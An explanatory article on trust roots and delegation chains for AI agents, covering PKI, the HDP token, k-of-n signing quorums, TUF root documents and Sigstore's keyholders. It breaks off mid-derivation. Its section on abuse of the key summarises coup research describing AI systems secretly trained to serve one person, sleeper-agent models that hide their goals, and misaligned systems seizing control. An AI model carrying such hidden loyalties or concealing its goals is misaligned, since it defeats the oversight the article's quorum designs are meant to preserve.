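# Alternatives to a single human trust root for autonomous agents

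## What a trust root is, and what it means to have one human at it

In computer security, a trust root is the key, or set of keys, that a verifier accepts without further proof and from which all other authority in a system derives. Web browsers use trust roots to recognise genuine websites, and routers use them to recognise genuine firmware. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as ordering goods or changing files without a person directing each step, now create a similar need. When an agent sends a request to another company's computer, that computer has to check whether someone entitled to authorise the request has done so. The authorisation usually traces back to a key that one person controls, a single human root. Some proposals, such as the Human Root of Trust framework, require a human at the end of this chain.

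Much current practice falls short even of that. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, describes people who give agents their own passwords, developers who equip agents with long-lived API keys (strings that give whoever holds them access to a service), and firms that run agents under an employee's local account. An agent with its user's password can impersonate the user, and the receiving service may have trouble telling the two apart. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, still left open how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

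### Keys, signatures, certificates and verifiers

A private key is a large secret number from which software computes a public key. The owner can publish the public key freely because nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from it.

A signature is a short string that software computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the string fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not who signed it or whether they had read the message.

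A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular subject. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the standard internet formats for certificates and for lists of revoked certificates, and gives an algorithm for checking a chain of certificates.

To rely on a certificate, a verifier (the system doing the checking) needs the issuer's public key, and to rely on that key it may need another certificate. The chain ends at a key that somebody has configured the verifier to accept. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) calls this key a trust anchor and defines it as a public key together with data that limits what the key may be used to validate. The paper stresses that trust anchors have only local significance, since each verifier has its own set. It also notes that a root is usually packaged as a certificate signed with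 its own key, which offers no useful evidence of the certificate's validity. Administrators therefore normally compare a fingerprint (a short digest of the certificate) with an authoritative source over another channel. A key is a root for a given verifier because someone configured the verifier to accept it, not because of anything in the key itself.

### A delegation chain

For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agents might buy bearings from a supplier's sales agents. The manufacturer's founder uses her private key to sign a grant that allows agent A, identified by its public key, to buy up to €50,000 of bearings a month until the end of December. Agent A coordinates purchasing but places no orders itself, so it signs a second grant that allows agent B to make one purchase of up to €4,000. Agent B signs an order and sends it to a sales agent along with both grants.

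Working backwards, the supplier's verifier checks the order against B's public key, which is in A's grant, and then checks A's grant against A's public key, which is in the founder's grant. It checks the founder's grant against the founder's public key, which is in the verifier's own store because someone at the supplier installed it when the two firms began trading. It also checks that each grant stays within the limits of the one above. The sequence of signed grants from the trust root to the agent that acts is called the delegation chain.

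The founder may be asleep throughout, and nobody asked her about this order. Having a human at the root therefore doesn't mean that a human approves each action. Firms often want that approval as well, but NIST warns that users learn to click "allow" without thinking if agents ask too often.

Every signature in a chain can also be valid when the instruction is wrong. The bearings order, for example, could be correctly signed at every step and still specify the wrong size. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as a way to divide up a task. It argues that current models comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter. A slight misreading near the top of a long chain can therefore spread downwards, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router".

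### Four powers of a root

The founder's key has four uses in this example. The founder can use it to admit agents, by settling which public keys count as the manufacturer's, and to authorise actions, either one order at a time or as a class of orders under a budget. The founder can also use it to change the rules: the budget, the list of trusted keys, and the number of signatures needed for approval. The fourth use is to revoke, which means withdrawing a grant or shutting out an agent before the expiry date.

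One person may hold all four powers or only some. The founder could keep the power to change the rules, let the purchasing manager admit agents, let the finance director approve large orders and let the night-shift security officer revoke. The term "single human root" would then fit only some of the powers. The power to change the rules matters most, since whoever holds it alone can take back the other three. Revocation is the easiest to share widely, because a thief with only that power can halt purchasing, which is costly, but cannot buy anything.

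The technical standards allow this kind of separation. Reddy and Wallace ask that a manager of trust roots be able to delegate a specific operation without delegating management of the roots. In their example, a manager delegates firmware signing and either permits or forbids the delegate to pass that authority on. A root may also delegate the publication of revocation lists. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) defines a structure in which data attached to a root limits the kinds of information or actions the root governs.

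Without such limits, however, a key trusted for one purpose tends to be trusted for others. Reddy and Wallace describe an administrator who installs a timestamping service's key in a shared store so that one program can check timestamps. Other programs that use the store may then accept the same key for certificates, which nobody intended. The common workaround was to keep separate stores for separate purposes.

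### The HDP token

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) is a recent and fully specified example of a chain with one key at its root. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposed it in March 2026 so that an agent far down a chain could verify that a human had authorised its task. An HDP token is a piece of structured text with six fields:

- the protocol version;
- a header, with the token's identifier, its times of issue and expiry, and an identifier for the working session;
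- the principal, meaning the human who authorised the task;
- the scope, which holds the request in plain language, the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent may use the network or store anything, and optionally the permitted tools and a maximum number of hops;
- the chain of hops, empty at first;
- the root signature.

The issuer, which creates the token, computes the root signature while the chain is still empty, so that it covers the version, header, principal and scope. Each agent that handles the task then adds a hop: its identifier, the time, a summary of its action and the number of the hop that triggered it. The signature on a hop covers the root signature, all the earlier hops with their signatures, and the new hop. If k is the signing key and σ₀ the root signature, the signature on the second hop is

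σ₂ = Sign(k, [σ₀, hop 1 with σ₁, hop 2]).

If anyone alters hop 1 afterwards, σ₁ no longer fits, and neither does σ₂ or any later signature. In the March design a verifier runs seven checks in order and rejects the token at the first failure:

1. The verifier recognises the protocol version.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The root signature fits the issuer's public key.
4. The hops run 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps or duplicates.
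5. Every hop signature fits.
6. The chain is no longer than the scope allows.
7. The session identifier matches the verifier's current session, which stops an attacker from reusing a token captured elsewhere.

The verifier needs the issuer's 32-byte public key, the session identifier and a clock, but no network connection. Dalugoda reports that verifying a chain of ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

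The two signature checks are reliable only if the issuer's private key stays secret. Dalugoda's threat model includes attackers who plant instructions in web pages, intercept tokens, replay them or try to forge them. It excludes an attacker who has the issuer's key, calling this "an operational security problem, not a protocol problem". That exclusion is defensible for a protocol designer, but it omits the worst case for a firm whose agents all depend on one key. Version 0.1 also makes a stolen key more damaging, because the issuer's key signs every hop and the agents sign nothing. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key could forge the founder's authorisation and a complete history of agents acting on it, and the forgery would pass all seven checks if it had the right session identifier.

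The human at the root may not be the principal listed in the token, because the issuer can be a system that signs on the principal's behalf. If the founder is listed as the principal but an IT administrator controls the signing key, the administrator is the single human root.

The protocol has changed since March. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) is an Internet-Draft of 6 October, a working document not endorsed by the internet's standards body. It removes the token from access decisions, so a service must neither grant nor refuse a request because of an HDP token. The reviewer Alan Karp had objected that running a second mechanism that can deny requests alongside the system's own access control is a well-known hazard, and Dalugoda agrees that it adds another point of attack. The token is now a record for auditors. Five checks remain, covering the version, the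 root signature, the order and structure of the hops, the hop signatures and the depth of the chain. Expiry and session are now left to the auditor to report. The reference software still ran the older checks when the draft appeared.

The October draft also states the limits of what the signatures prove more openly. A hop signature covers only what came before it, so an agent can cut hops off the end of the chain, for instance to hide what its sub-agents did, and the shorter chain still verifies. The March paper had counted the removal of any hop as detectable. A hop shows that the issuer recorded an agent's involvement, but not that the agent knew of it or agreed. Since only the issuer can sign, an agent must contact the issuer each time it adds a hop, which Dalugoda concedes is awkward when the agents belong to different organisations.

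In the bearings order, an HDP token could therefore help an auditor compare what the founder asked for with how each agent interpreted it, while another mechanism would control whether the supplier ships. The draft points to capability systems such as UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), in which each delegator signs its own grant and authority can only narrow with each delegation. The two grants in the example follow this model. An HDP hop cannot narrow authority, so agent A would need a new token from the issuer to record a €4,000 limit. HDP can link separate approvals by two people, but quorum approval is only planned.

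### Three arrangements with several roots

Suppose the founder wants to share the root, and four colleagues receive their own keys. "We have five trust roots" could then describe three quite different systems.

In one of them, any one of the five keys is enough, so the supplier accepts a grant signed by the founder or any of her colleagues. Her colleagues can still sign grants when she is on holiday or loses her key, but a thief still needs only one key and now has five to target. Ordinary stores of trust roots often work this way. Reddy and Wallace observe that a root's mere presence in a store often gives it implicit authority in every context where programs use that store.

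A k-of-n quorum instead requires several keys to sign the same grant. If three of five must sign, a thief needs three keys, but the firm can't authorise anything new if three keys are lost or three holders refuse. Suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and that the thefts are independent. With the founder's key alone, the chance that a thief can sign grants is 1%. With five keys, it rises to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, if the verifier accepts any one signature, and falls to about 0.001% if the verifier requires three. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since five colleagues with the same model of phone could lose their keys to the same flaw.

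The remaining possibility is that each root is valid only in its own domain. The manufacturer's root is valid for purchasing agents and the supplier's for sales agents, so neither can be used to create agents for the other. This doesn't require a quorum, and each firm may still have one person at its root. The separation limits the damage from a stolen key, because a thief with the founder's key can create fake purchasing agents but no sales agents. The manufacturer could also put a three-of-five quorum at its own root.

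The containment lasts only as long as each verifier enforces it. Reddy and Wallace describe how it can fail. Two organisations negotiate a cross-certificate, by which one vouches for the other's authority within agreed limits. Then someone installs the other organisation's key directly as a root, which lets the software build a path that avoids the cross-certificate and its limits. If an administrator at the supplier installed the manufacturer's key this way, without limits, the founder could sign a certificate for a sales agent of the supplier, and the supplier's own systems would accept it.

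## The argument for replacing one person, and the case for keeping one

The manufacturer's founder could go on signing every grant herself. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. One person can lose a key, fall victim to a thief or sign under threat.
2. That person can also leave the firm, die or misuse the key.
3. Whoever controls the root controls every agent below it.
4. If several people have to sign, each of these failures becomes less likely or less harmful.
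5. A system whose agents can do serious harm should therefore have several signers at its root.

The claim that several signers help is the weakest of these premises, because it depends on who the signers are and how many must sign. The main opposing view is that an agent needs one human behind it, because otherwise nobody is accountable for what it does.

### Losing the key or its holder

People lose keys and sign under pressure, but how often this happens is less clear. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), a preprint from the Zurich company MolTrust, lists lost and compelled keys among the reasons not to rely on one person, but gives no figures.

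If the founder loses her key, existing grants run until they expire and nobody can renew them. If a thief copies it, the thief can create purchasing agents until someone notices. If she signs under threat, the signature is as valid as any other, so the supplier's verifier accepts it.

Some precautions against one failure make another worse. A spare copy of the key in a bank safe guards against loss but gives thieves a second target. A chip that never releases the key prevents copying, but a founder who loses her phone may then lose the key for good. Neither precaution helps against coercion, and a fingerprint check doesn't either, because a founder acting under threat can still pass it.

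The temptation to steal a key or threaten its holder grows with what the key controls. A budget of €50,000 a month for bearings is a poor target. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum post by a newcomer to AI governance, predicts that people plotting a coup would try to "pressure, co-opt or infiltrate" whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. At the time, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and was choosing which organisations could use it for defence. The prediction is speculative, but the incentive would be the same for any root that controls enough power.

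Death and departure raise the question of how long a person can serve as a root. Kroehl considers a neighbouring problem: who could certify, over many years, that the owner of a marketplace or consortium had followed its own published admission rules? Kroehl rejects three candidates:

- **A person.** Founders and named operators leave, companies change hands, and evidence that only one person can vouch for is "mere testimony".
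- **A single blockchain**, meaning a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It can halt, censor entries or split into rival versions.
- **A single running service.** An attacker can compromise it, and its operator or a government can shut it down.

A firm that replaced its founder with a ledger or a server would still have a single point of failure. Kroehl would instead rely on public conditions that anyone can recompute.

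Only part of this objection carries over to a trust root. A certifier reports a fact, and there may be better evidence for it than one person's word. When the founder signs a grant, she gives agent A permission to spend €50,000 rather than reporting a permission it already has. No public calculation could replace her, because somebody still has to decide what the firm should buy. Kroehl's protocol likewise leaves authority with whoever already holds it. MolTrust hasn't solved the problem yet either, because one organisation runs its registry, which held only dozens of agents in June 2026.

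The point about time still applies, but it supports naming a successor more directly than it supports a quorum. The founder could arrange for a deputy's key to take effect when she dies or leaves, and the firm would still have one signer at a time. Someone then has to declare that she has gone, and anyone who can do that alone can take over the root. A careful succession plan therefore tends to need several people to make that declaration, even if one person signs everything else.

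### What control of the root gives

Controlling the root does not guarantee control of every agent below it. The supplier can limit what it accepts from the manufacturer's root, no matter who holds the key. Agents may also refuse some instructions even when the signatures are valid.

Other people may control the agents without using the root. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe one way in their 2025 report on coups, summarised in *AI-enabled coups*, their post on the forum LessWrong. A developer could train AI systems to appear to serve their users and the law while secretly pursuing one person's aims. If those systems helped to design their successors, they could pass on this secret loyalty. The report cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Five honest signers at the manufacturer could unknowingly approve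 such an agent.

### A holder who abuses the key

A founder who wanted to loot her firm would need help if it were staffed by people. A purchasing clerk would have to place false orders, a warehouse manager would have to sign for goods that never came, and a bookkeeper would have to pay the invoices. Any of them might refuse or call the police. If agents did all these jobs and acted on any instruction with a valid delegation chain, she could loot the firm alone, using only her key.

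Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, but that AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. In a fictional example from their report on AI-enabled coups, the head of a US government AI project gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He then orders those systems to build the same loyalty into everything they design, including military software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, likewise contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with one that a small group could carry out using highly advanced AI.

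The loss of human cooperation can happen wherever obedient agents take over a job that used to require several people. The report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, but a purchasing fleet can cause the same loss without those abilities.

One person's control of many agents is not in itself a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In the manufacturer's case, the bank can freeze payments, an auditor can report the founder, and the supplier can delete her key from its store. The danger is much greater if she can switch off these checks, for instance because the agents that audit the accounts take their authority from the same key.

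The coup report similarly warns that a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It relies partly on measures that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight. Inside a firm, requiring a quorum to change the rules would offer similar protection.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists several objections to treating concentration as the main danger. A sole AI developer would have no rivals, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety, and dangerous capabilities would be harder to misuse if only one actor had them. Voters, courts and the press may also keep power distributed without special measures. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and technical work could reduce the same risks, and that a struggle for sole control could itself make people reckless. It is unsure whether concentration would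 make the other risks from AI better or worse on balance.

A commenter on the LessWrong post assumed that a takeover by a few humans would destroy 10% of the future's value and a takeover by AI systems would destroy all of it. On these assumptions, the expected share of value lost without a human takeover equals the probability of an AI takeover. A human takeover that rules out an AI takeover is therefore the lesser evil whenever that probability is above 10%.

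A reply agreed that the remaining risk of an AI takeover would probably be lower after a successful human coup, but disputed that a coup simply replaces an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader could not easily use people to supervise the AI systems and would have to trust those systems. The attempt would then give misaligned systems a chance to take over. A founder who has replaced her staff with agents faces the same problem on a small scale, because fewer people are watching either her or the agents.

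### When more signers help

A quorum restores some of the human cooperation that agents made unnecessary. If three of five colleagues must approve a grant, a dishonest founder needs two accomplices. The forum post on Mythos argues that more capable models shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause targeted political disruption. A k-of-n quorum requires at least k people for anything that needs the root's signature, provided each key has a different holder.

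In a k-of-n scheme, a thief needs k keys to issue a grant, while n − k + 1 lost keys or refusals are enough to stop new grants.

| Rule | Keys a thief needs | Lost keys or refusals that stop new grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Only rules with k above one and below n improve on the founder's single key in both columns. If two partners must both sign, theft is harder, but either can stop all purchasing by losing a key or falling out with the other.

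The table counts keys, but several keys can fail for the same reason. Five directors who live in one country may all receive the same court order, and then the quorum protects against legal compulsion no better than one director would. Having several directors helps most when they aren't exposed to the same threats.

Protection against abuse also requires signers who can refuse, because otherwise the verifier can count three signatures for a decision that only one person made. Four colleagues whom the founder hired and can dismiss may sign whatever she gives them. One commenter on the LessWrong post worried, more cynically, that leaders who claim to be preventing an AI-enabled coup may install their allies to supervise the AI companies. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. It therefore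 matters who chooses the signers. For the same reason, the signers must understand what they are approving, and the founder must be unable to change the list of signers or the size of the quorum with her key alone.

Dividing the work is another way to limit the founder. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would have separate bodies write the rules, do the work and check the output before anyone relies on it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its main example is a design for cross-border settlement, not a trial. It concerns agents more than key holders, but the manufacturer could adapt it by letting the founder set budgets while an outside auditor approves payments. This would protect the firm only if the auditor's authority did not come from the founder's key.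 If one root admits the agents for all three roles, its holder can replace any of them.

### The case for one accountable human

*The Human Root of Trust*, a whitepaper published without a named author in February 2026, argues that the internet's accounts, contracts and API keys assume a human at the other end, and that agents have broken that assumption. It distinguishes agents with no human behind them, agents tied to a human only by a username or key that someone could steal, and agents whose human is known but which leave no record of what they did. Its remedy is the principle that "every agent must trace to a human", which it calls a moral claim and not a technical requirement.

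The proposed chain has three parts. A biometric check establishes that the principal is "a single, real human being" and not a company or a bot. A key on a trusted device then ties that person to the authorisation. A control layer checks each action against the authorisation before the agent acts, and signs a receipt afterwards. The whitepaper allows the chain to be built either with a global proof-of-human service and keys held in software, or with the fingerprint or face readers and security chips already in people's devices.

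It doesn't explain at length why a company would be unsuitable as the trust root, but there is a good argument. A company can pay a fine, but the people who made its decisions can each say that the decision belonged to someone else. Five signers can do the same. For example, the finance director might say he signed because the founder had, and the founder might say she signed because she thought the lawyer had read the document. A sole signer has no such excuse, and knowing this may make her read more carefully. With a sole signer, a supplier who has doubts about a large order also knows whom to call.

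This is a serious argument for accountability, but it doesn't show that there must be only one signer. According to the whitepaper, regulators will ask who is responsible, trading partners will ask whether a real human is behind a transaction, and auditors will ask for the chain from the action back to a person. If three named directors signed the grant, the manufacturer could answer all of them. The chain would lead back to three people, each of whom would have a recorded decision to defend. It would remain to be settled how the law would divide the blame among them, but the manufacturer could not claim that nobody had approved the order.

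The whitepaper contrasts the "single" human with companies, bots and synthetic personas, and never argues against two humans signing together, so its wording leaves room for a quorum. Its biometric check could even strengthen a quorum, because recognising each person only once would stop the founder from holding three of the five keys under different names.

The whitepaper criticizes present systems because nobody knows which human is accountable. But to protect privacy, its proof of humanity would let a person prove that she is a unique human without necessarily revealing who she is. The whitepaper promises receipts fit for legal proceedings, but doesn't explain how a court would get from an anonymous proof to a name. Three named signers would be easier to hold to account than one anonymous signer.

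The design also still needs a protocol. The project's website describes *The Human Root of Trust* as "Not a product. Not a standard. A principle", and the whitepaper invites cryptographers to write the specification and engineers to find what is wrong with it.

In the personal blog post *Whose Trust Is It Anyway?*, Munro reaches a similar principle from the experience of building an app with an AI model. Munro argues that an agent has no intent of its own and acts on intent borrowed from a human, so it is the human's identity that needs checking. But Munro places responsibility for the app with "me and the team". Several people may therefore be answerable for the result, even if one person's intent started the work.

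A firm can keep one person clearly accountable without giving her sole control. The manufacturer could require the founder's signature plus any two of her four colleagues'. No grant could then go out without her signature, and she could not issue one alone. But the firm would again depend on her key, and if she lost it, the other four could not authorise anything. Requiring any three of the five signatures avoids that problem, but then a grant may go out that she never saw, which makes it harder to hold her accountable for it.

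### When one signer is the better choice

For many agents, the burden of a quorum would outweigh its benefits. ACGP's *Bootstrap Trust*, a deployment guide for an agent-governance protocol still in alpha, is unusual in specifying when one root is enough. Its root belongs to a "steward", a service that evaluates agents' actions and signs its decisions. One steward root for each environment (development, staging or production) is enough if a single evaluator is acceptable and the operator can distribute its key through ordinary configuration management and accepts that the steward will check only a sample of the low-risk actions that agents approve locally. The guide calls for further controls when several organisations must trust the same steward or when agents must not be able to bypass it.

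These conditions don't specify how many people should control the service. ACGP lets each operator decide who may override the steward. An operator that gives this power to one administrator still has a single human trust root, even though the key belongs to a machine.

Low stakes are the simplest reason to keep one signer. If an agent can spend at most €200 a month on office supplies, the worst theft costs less than the time three directors would spend approving its grants. A low budget doesn't guarantee low stakes, though, since an agent that spends nothing may still be able to delete customer records.

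A personal agent usually has one natural principal. If a woman's agent books her trains and answers her messages, a co-signer would learn where she travels and whom she writes to, and could veto her plans. The Human Root of Trust's version with keys in the device suits this case, since it is meant for homes and personal devices. She may still want someone who can help her recover a lost key, but that person doesn't need a say in her bookings.

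Sometimes there is no second signer worth trusting. Suppose the founder's only partner is someone she suspects of stealing from the firm. If either of them can sign, he can issue orders without having to steal her key. If both must sign, he can block every order until she gives him what he wants. She is safer with one key and an outside auditor until she finds a second signer she trusts.

If an agent starts ordering the wrong parts at three in the morning, the security officer should be able to shut it out without waking two directors. ACGP likewise advises operators to prefer tighter restrictions when trust is uncertain. Raising the budget or adding a trusted key can usually wait until morning, and a firm makes these changes rarely enough that collecting three signatures is a small burden.

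## Starting from a document signed by several parties

The most direct way to replace the founder with several people is to have each verifier store a root document instead of the founder's public key. A root document is a signed file that lists the trusted keys, the number of signatures needed to change the list, a version number and an expiry date. A system that starts from a root document signed by a quorum has a quorum-signed bootstrap.

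The best-developed rules for such documents come from The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates that grew out of work begun in 2009. TUF protects computers against attackers who pass off malicious programs as updates. Its rules suit agents too, because a verifier that checks agents must also track changes to a list of trusted keys over the years.

### Writing and signing the first version

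Suppose the manufacturer's five signers are the founder, the purchasing manager, the finance director, the security officer and the firm's lawyer. They have to agree on this list and on the size of the quorum before they touch any software, and they settle on three of five. Each signer creates a key pair on a separate device and gives the others only the public key. One of them then writes version 1 of the root document, which might contain:

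- the version number and an expiry date one year away;
- the five signers' public keys, any three of which can change the document;
- a key with which the purchasing department admits agents;
- the founder's and finance director's keys again, both needed to set a monthly budget;
- the security officer's key again, which alone can revoke an agent.

TUF's root document has a similar structure. It assigns keys to roles and gives each role its own quorum, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* calls the signature threshold. The root role controls these assignments. A "targets" role vouches for the files that computers may install, and can delegate part of that authority, much as agent A passes a smaller budget to agent B. Two other roles, "snapshot" and "timestamp", let a computer check that its set of files is current and consistent.

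With roles divided like this, the five signers approve the list of keys but not each grant made under it. The Update Framework advises keeping root keys offline, which makes them impractical for approving every order of bearings. A thief who steals the purchasing department's key can therefore admit fake agents without a quorum. The thief can't change the root document, though, so three signers can publish a new version that omits the stolen key.

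All the signers must sign exactly the same bytes, but they can do so from different places. arcanesys' *RFC-0010*, a draft design for managing a fleet of servers, describes a signing session in which two of three named people must sign each software release. (The "agents" in this design are ordinary programs on each server, not AI.) The build system writes the release file in a fixed format, along with a summary of changes since the last release. Each signer opens the session on a separate workstation, reads the summary, touches a hardware key to sign and uploads the signature. When two signatures have arrived, the system bundles them with the file, and the fleet's control server checks each one against the list of signers. An unfinished session expires after seven days. Rejecting a release with only one signature is among the design's completion criteria, so it is a goal and not yet a result.

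Three signatures would be enough for the manufacturer's version 1, but it is worth collecting all five to check that every public key was recorded correctly. If someone has copied the lawyer's key wrongly, her signature will fail to verify on the first day rather than in a crisis two years later.

### Delivering the first copy

The supplier's verifier now needs version 1. Suppose it downloads the file from a website and finds three valid signatures from keys on the list. The signatures prove almost nothing, because the list came in the same file. A thief can create five new keys in a few seconds, write a root document that names them, and sign it with three of them, and this document will pass the same check.

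As with any trust root, the verifier has to accept the first copy of the document without proof. A signature from a well-known auditor wouldn't help, because the verifier would then need a reason to trust the auditor's key. The Update Framework therefore assumes that a good copy of the first root document came with the software by a separate route, and it lists securing arbitrary first installations as a non-goal.

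The separate route could be a signed contract with the document's fingerprint printed in an annex, a visit to the supplier with a memory stick, or a telephone call in which the lawyer reads out the fingerprint. Several routes are better than one. If each of the five signers publishes the fingerprint independently and the supplier compares all five, a thief can succeed only by tampering with all of them or if nobody investigates a mismatch.

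This step can easily make a single person the trust root again. If one administrator at the supplier installs the document, that administrator decides which five people the verifier trusts, however carefully the manufacturer chose them. If the document comes packaged in the verifier's software, whoever builds that software has the same control.

Software can also make it unclear where the first copy came from. In January 2026, *feat(ngclient): require explicit bootstrap argument* (1seal, 2026) proposed that TUF's Python software require programmers either to supply a trusted root document themselves, which it recommends, or to state explicitly that the program should start from whatever copy is already in its local folder. Otherwise, someone who can write to that folder could plant a root document there, and a programmer who never made the choice might not realise that the program relied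 on the local copy.

Later versions can come from any source, because the verifier can check them against the version it already has. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a TUF-based set of rules for distributing developer tools, lets several mirror sites serve the same files without changing what the client trusts.

### Accepting the next version

After a year the finance director retires, and the signers publish version 2 with her successor's key in place of hers. Under The Update Framework's rules, a verifier that trusts version N of the root document updates as follows:

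1. It tries to download version N + 1. If there is none, it goes to step 5.
2. It checks that a quorum of the keys listed in version N has signed the new document, and that a quorum of the keys listed in the new document has signed it too. Each key counts once, however many signatures it supplies.
3. It checks that the version number is exactly N + 1.
4. It saves the new document as its trusted copy and returns to step 1.
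5. It checks that the copy it now trusts has not expired. If it has, the verifier stops and reports a possible attack.

A new version needs signatures from a quorum of the old list so that people can't appoint themselves. If signatures from the new list were enough, a thief with five new keys could publish version 2. The new version also needs a quorum from the new list, because three old signers could otherwise publish a list with mistyped keys, and then nobody could ever sign version 3. Requiring those signatures ensures that enough of the new keys work on the day the list takes effect.

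The two quorums can differ in size. In the specification's example, version 1 sets a quorum of two and version 2 sets a quorum of three, so version 2 needs signatures from at least two people on the old list and three on the new one. A signer who is on both lists counts towards both. The founder, the lawyer and the security officer could therefore install the new finance director without his signature, though asking for it would be sensible for the same reason that all five signed version 1.

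Version numbers stop an attacker from bringing back an old list. If version 4 removed a stolen key that version 3 still trusted, a verifier that has reached version 4 will reject version 3. A verifier that has been switched off since version 1 has to work through versions 2, 3 and 4 in order, because each version must be signed with keys listed in the previous one. The operator must therefore keep every old version available.

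An attacker who controls the download site can still hide version 4 and leave a verifier on version 3. TUF calls this a freeze attack, and it requires no stolen keys. The expiry date limits how long the attack can last. With a one-year expiry, the verifier might go on trusting the stolen key for most of a year. A one-month expiry would shorten that, but three signers would have to produce a new document every month. If they miss a deadline, the verifier stops when the document expires. It can resume once they publish the next one, because it looks for a newer version before it checks the date.

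A verifier ignores expiry dates on intermediate versions, so one that starts from version 1 will accept any version 2 with the right signatures, however old version 1 is. Someone who collects three retired keys from the original list and controls what the verifier downloads can make it accept a forged series of versions. The signers should destroy retired keys, and the firm should ship new verifiers with a recent root document.

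None of these rules helps once a thief holds a quorum of current keys. He can sign a next version that lists only his own keys, and verifiers will accept it. The honest signers then have to deliver a new first copy by the separate route. The Update Framework describes safe recovery from this as "nearly impossible", since the attacker may already have installed malicious software on the affected machines. A thief with a quorum of the manufacturer's keys could likewise have already placed orders, and a new root document would not undo them.

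### Sigstore's five keyholders

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has used a quorum-signed root since 2021. Its root document lists which of the service's keys and certificates users' software should trust. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the plan for creating this document. The organisers chose five experienced members of the Sigstore community from different companies, industries and regions. They were to create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream and publish the public keys in an open repository, where viewers could check them as they appeared. All five would sign the first root document, and later versions would need signatures from only a majority.

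The live stream partly solved the problem of the first copy. A viewer who noted down the keys could later compare them with the copy in a piece of software, without having to trust the person who packaged it. Operators of the internet's domain name system also hold witnessed ceremonies for its root key. Sigstore's *root signing*, an early set of instructions, has the community elect a conductor, who need not hold a key, to lead the participants through four rounds: adding keys, signing the root and targets documents, signing the snapshot, and signing the timestamp.

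In October 2024, Sigstore's *root-signing*, the guide to the project's signing repository, described a quorum of three out of five keyholders. The same five people also sign the targets document, which limits the number of offline keys. As of April 2026, *Our foundations of trust*, from a preview of the project's website, still described five community members responsible for all policy changes. Keyholders serve for terms, so the membership can change. The record of one signing event, from May 2024 or earlier, shows sign-offs by Joshua Lock, Bob Callaway, Santiago Torres-Arias, Dan Lorenc and Marina Moore, among others. Some of the addresses in the record belong to Google, Purdue University and the security company Chainguard.

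Signing has become more routine since the live stream. *Rewriting root signing* (Kukkonen, 2024) describes how the project rebuilt the process around TUF-on-CI, a tool that organises signing through a code repository. According to a copy of Sigstore's manual for keyholders, each keyholder reviews the proposed changes, signs with a hardware key and submits the signature, and can expect to do this two or three times a year.

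A valid change to the root document can still cause failures for users with older software. Sigstore announced a new root that made no functional changes but followed a later edition of the TUF specification. Versions of Cosign, its signing tool, older than 2.2.0 could not load it. In a fleet of agents, a trading partner's old verifier could likewise fail to load a new root, even though every signature was valid.

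Smaller organisations may find this too much work. In *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment*, Petrov (2026), who set up software signing on a closed network, treats Sigstore's arrangement as the reference for security but finds it "excessive" for one company's internal use. A company can keep the format and drop the quorum. In June 2026, Thomson Reuters' root document listed one signer and required one signature (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company gets version numbers, expiry dates and an orderly way to replace the key, but it still has a single human root. The Update Framework even permits a single key for the whole system, but warns that this is insecure.

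### When two quorums sign different documents

A verifier that trusts version 2 accepts any properly signed version 3, even if another one exists. Suppose the purchasing manager is dishonest. He shows the founder and the lawyer a version 3 that replaces the security officer's key, saying that she has lost her phone. He shows the finance director and the security officer a different version 3, which replaces the lawyer's key. He signs both, so each has three valid signatures. The four honest signers have each signed one version 3 and believe it is the only one.

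The purchasing manager can now send one document to some suppliers and the other to the rest, and the suppliers will disagree about who may sign for the manufacturer. TUF's version check doesn't detect this, because both documents have the correct version number.

Whether he can succeed depends on how much two quorums overlap. Let n be the number of signers and k the size of the quorum. Two quorums contain 2k places between them, but there are only n people to fill those places. If s people belong to both quorums, the number of different people involved is 2k − s, which can't exceed n. Therefore

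s ≥ 2k − n.

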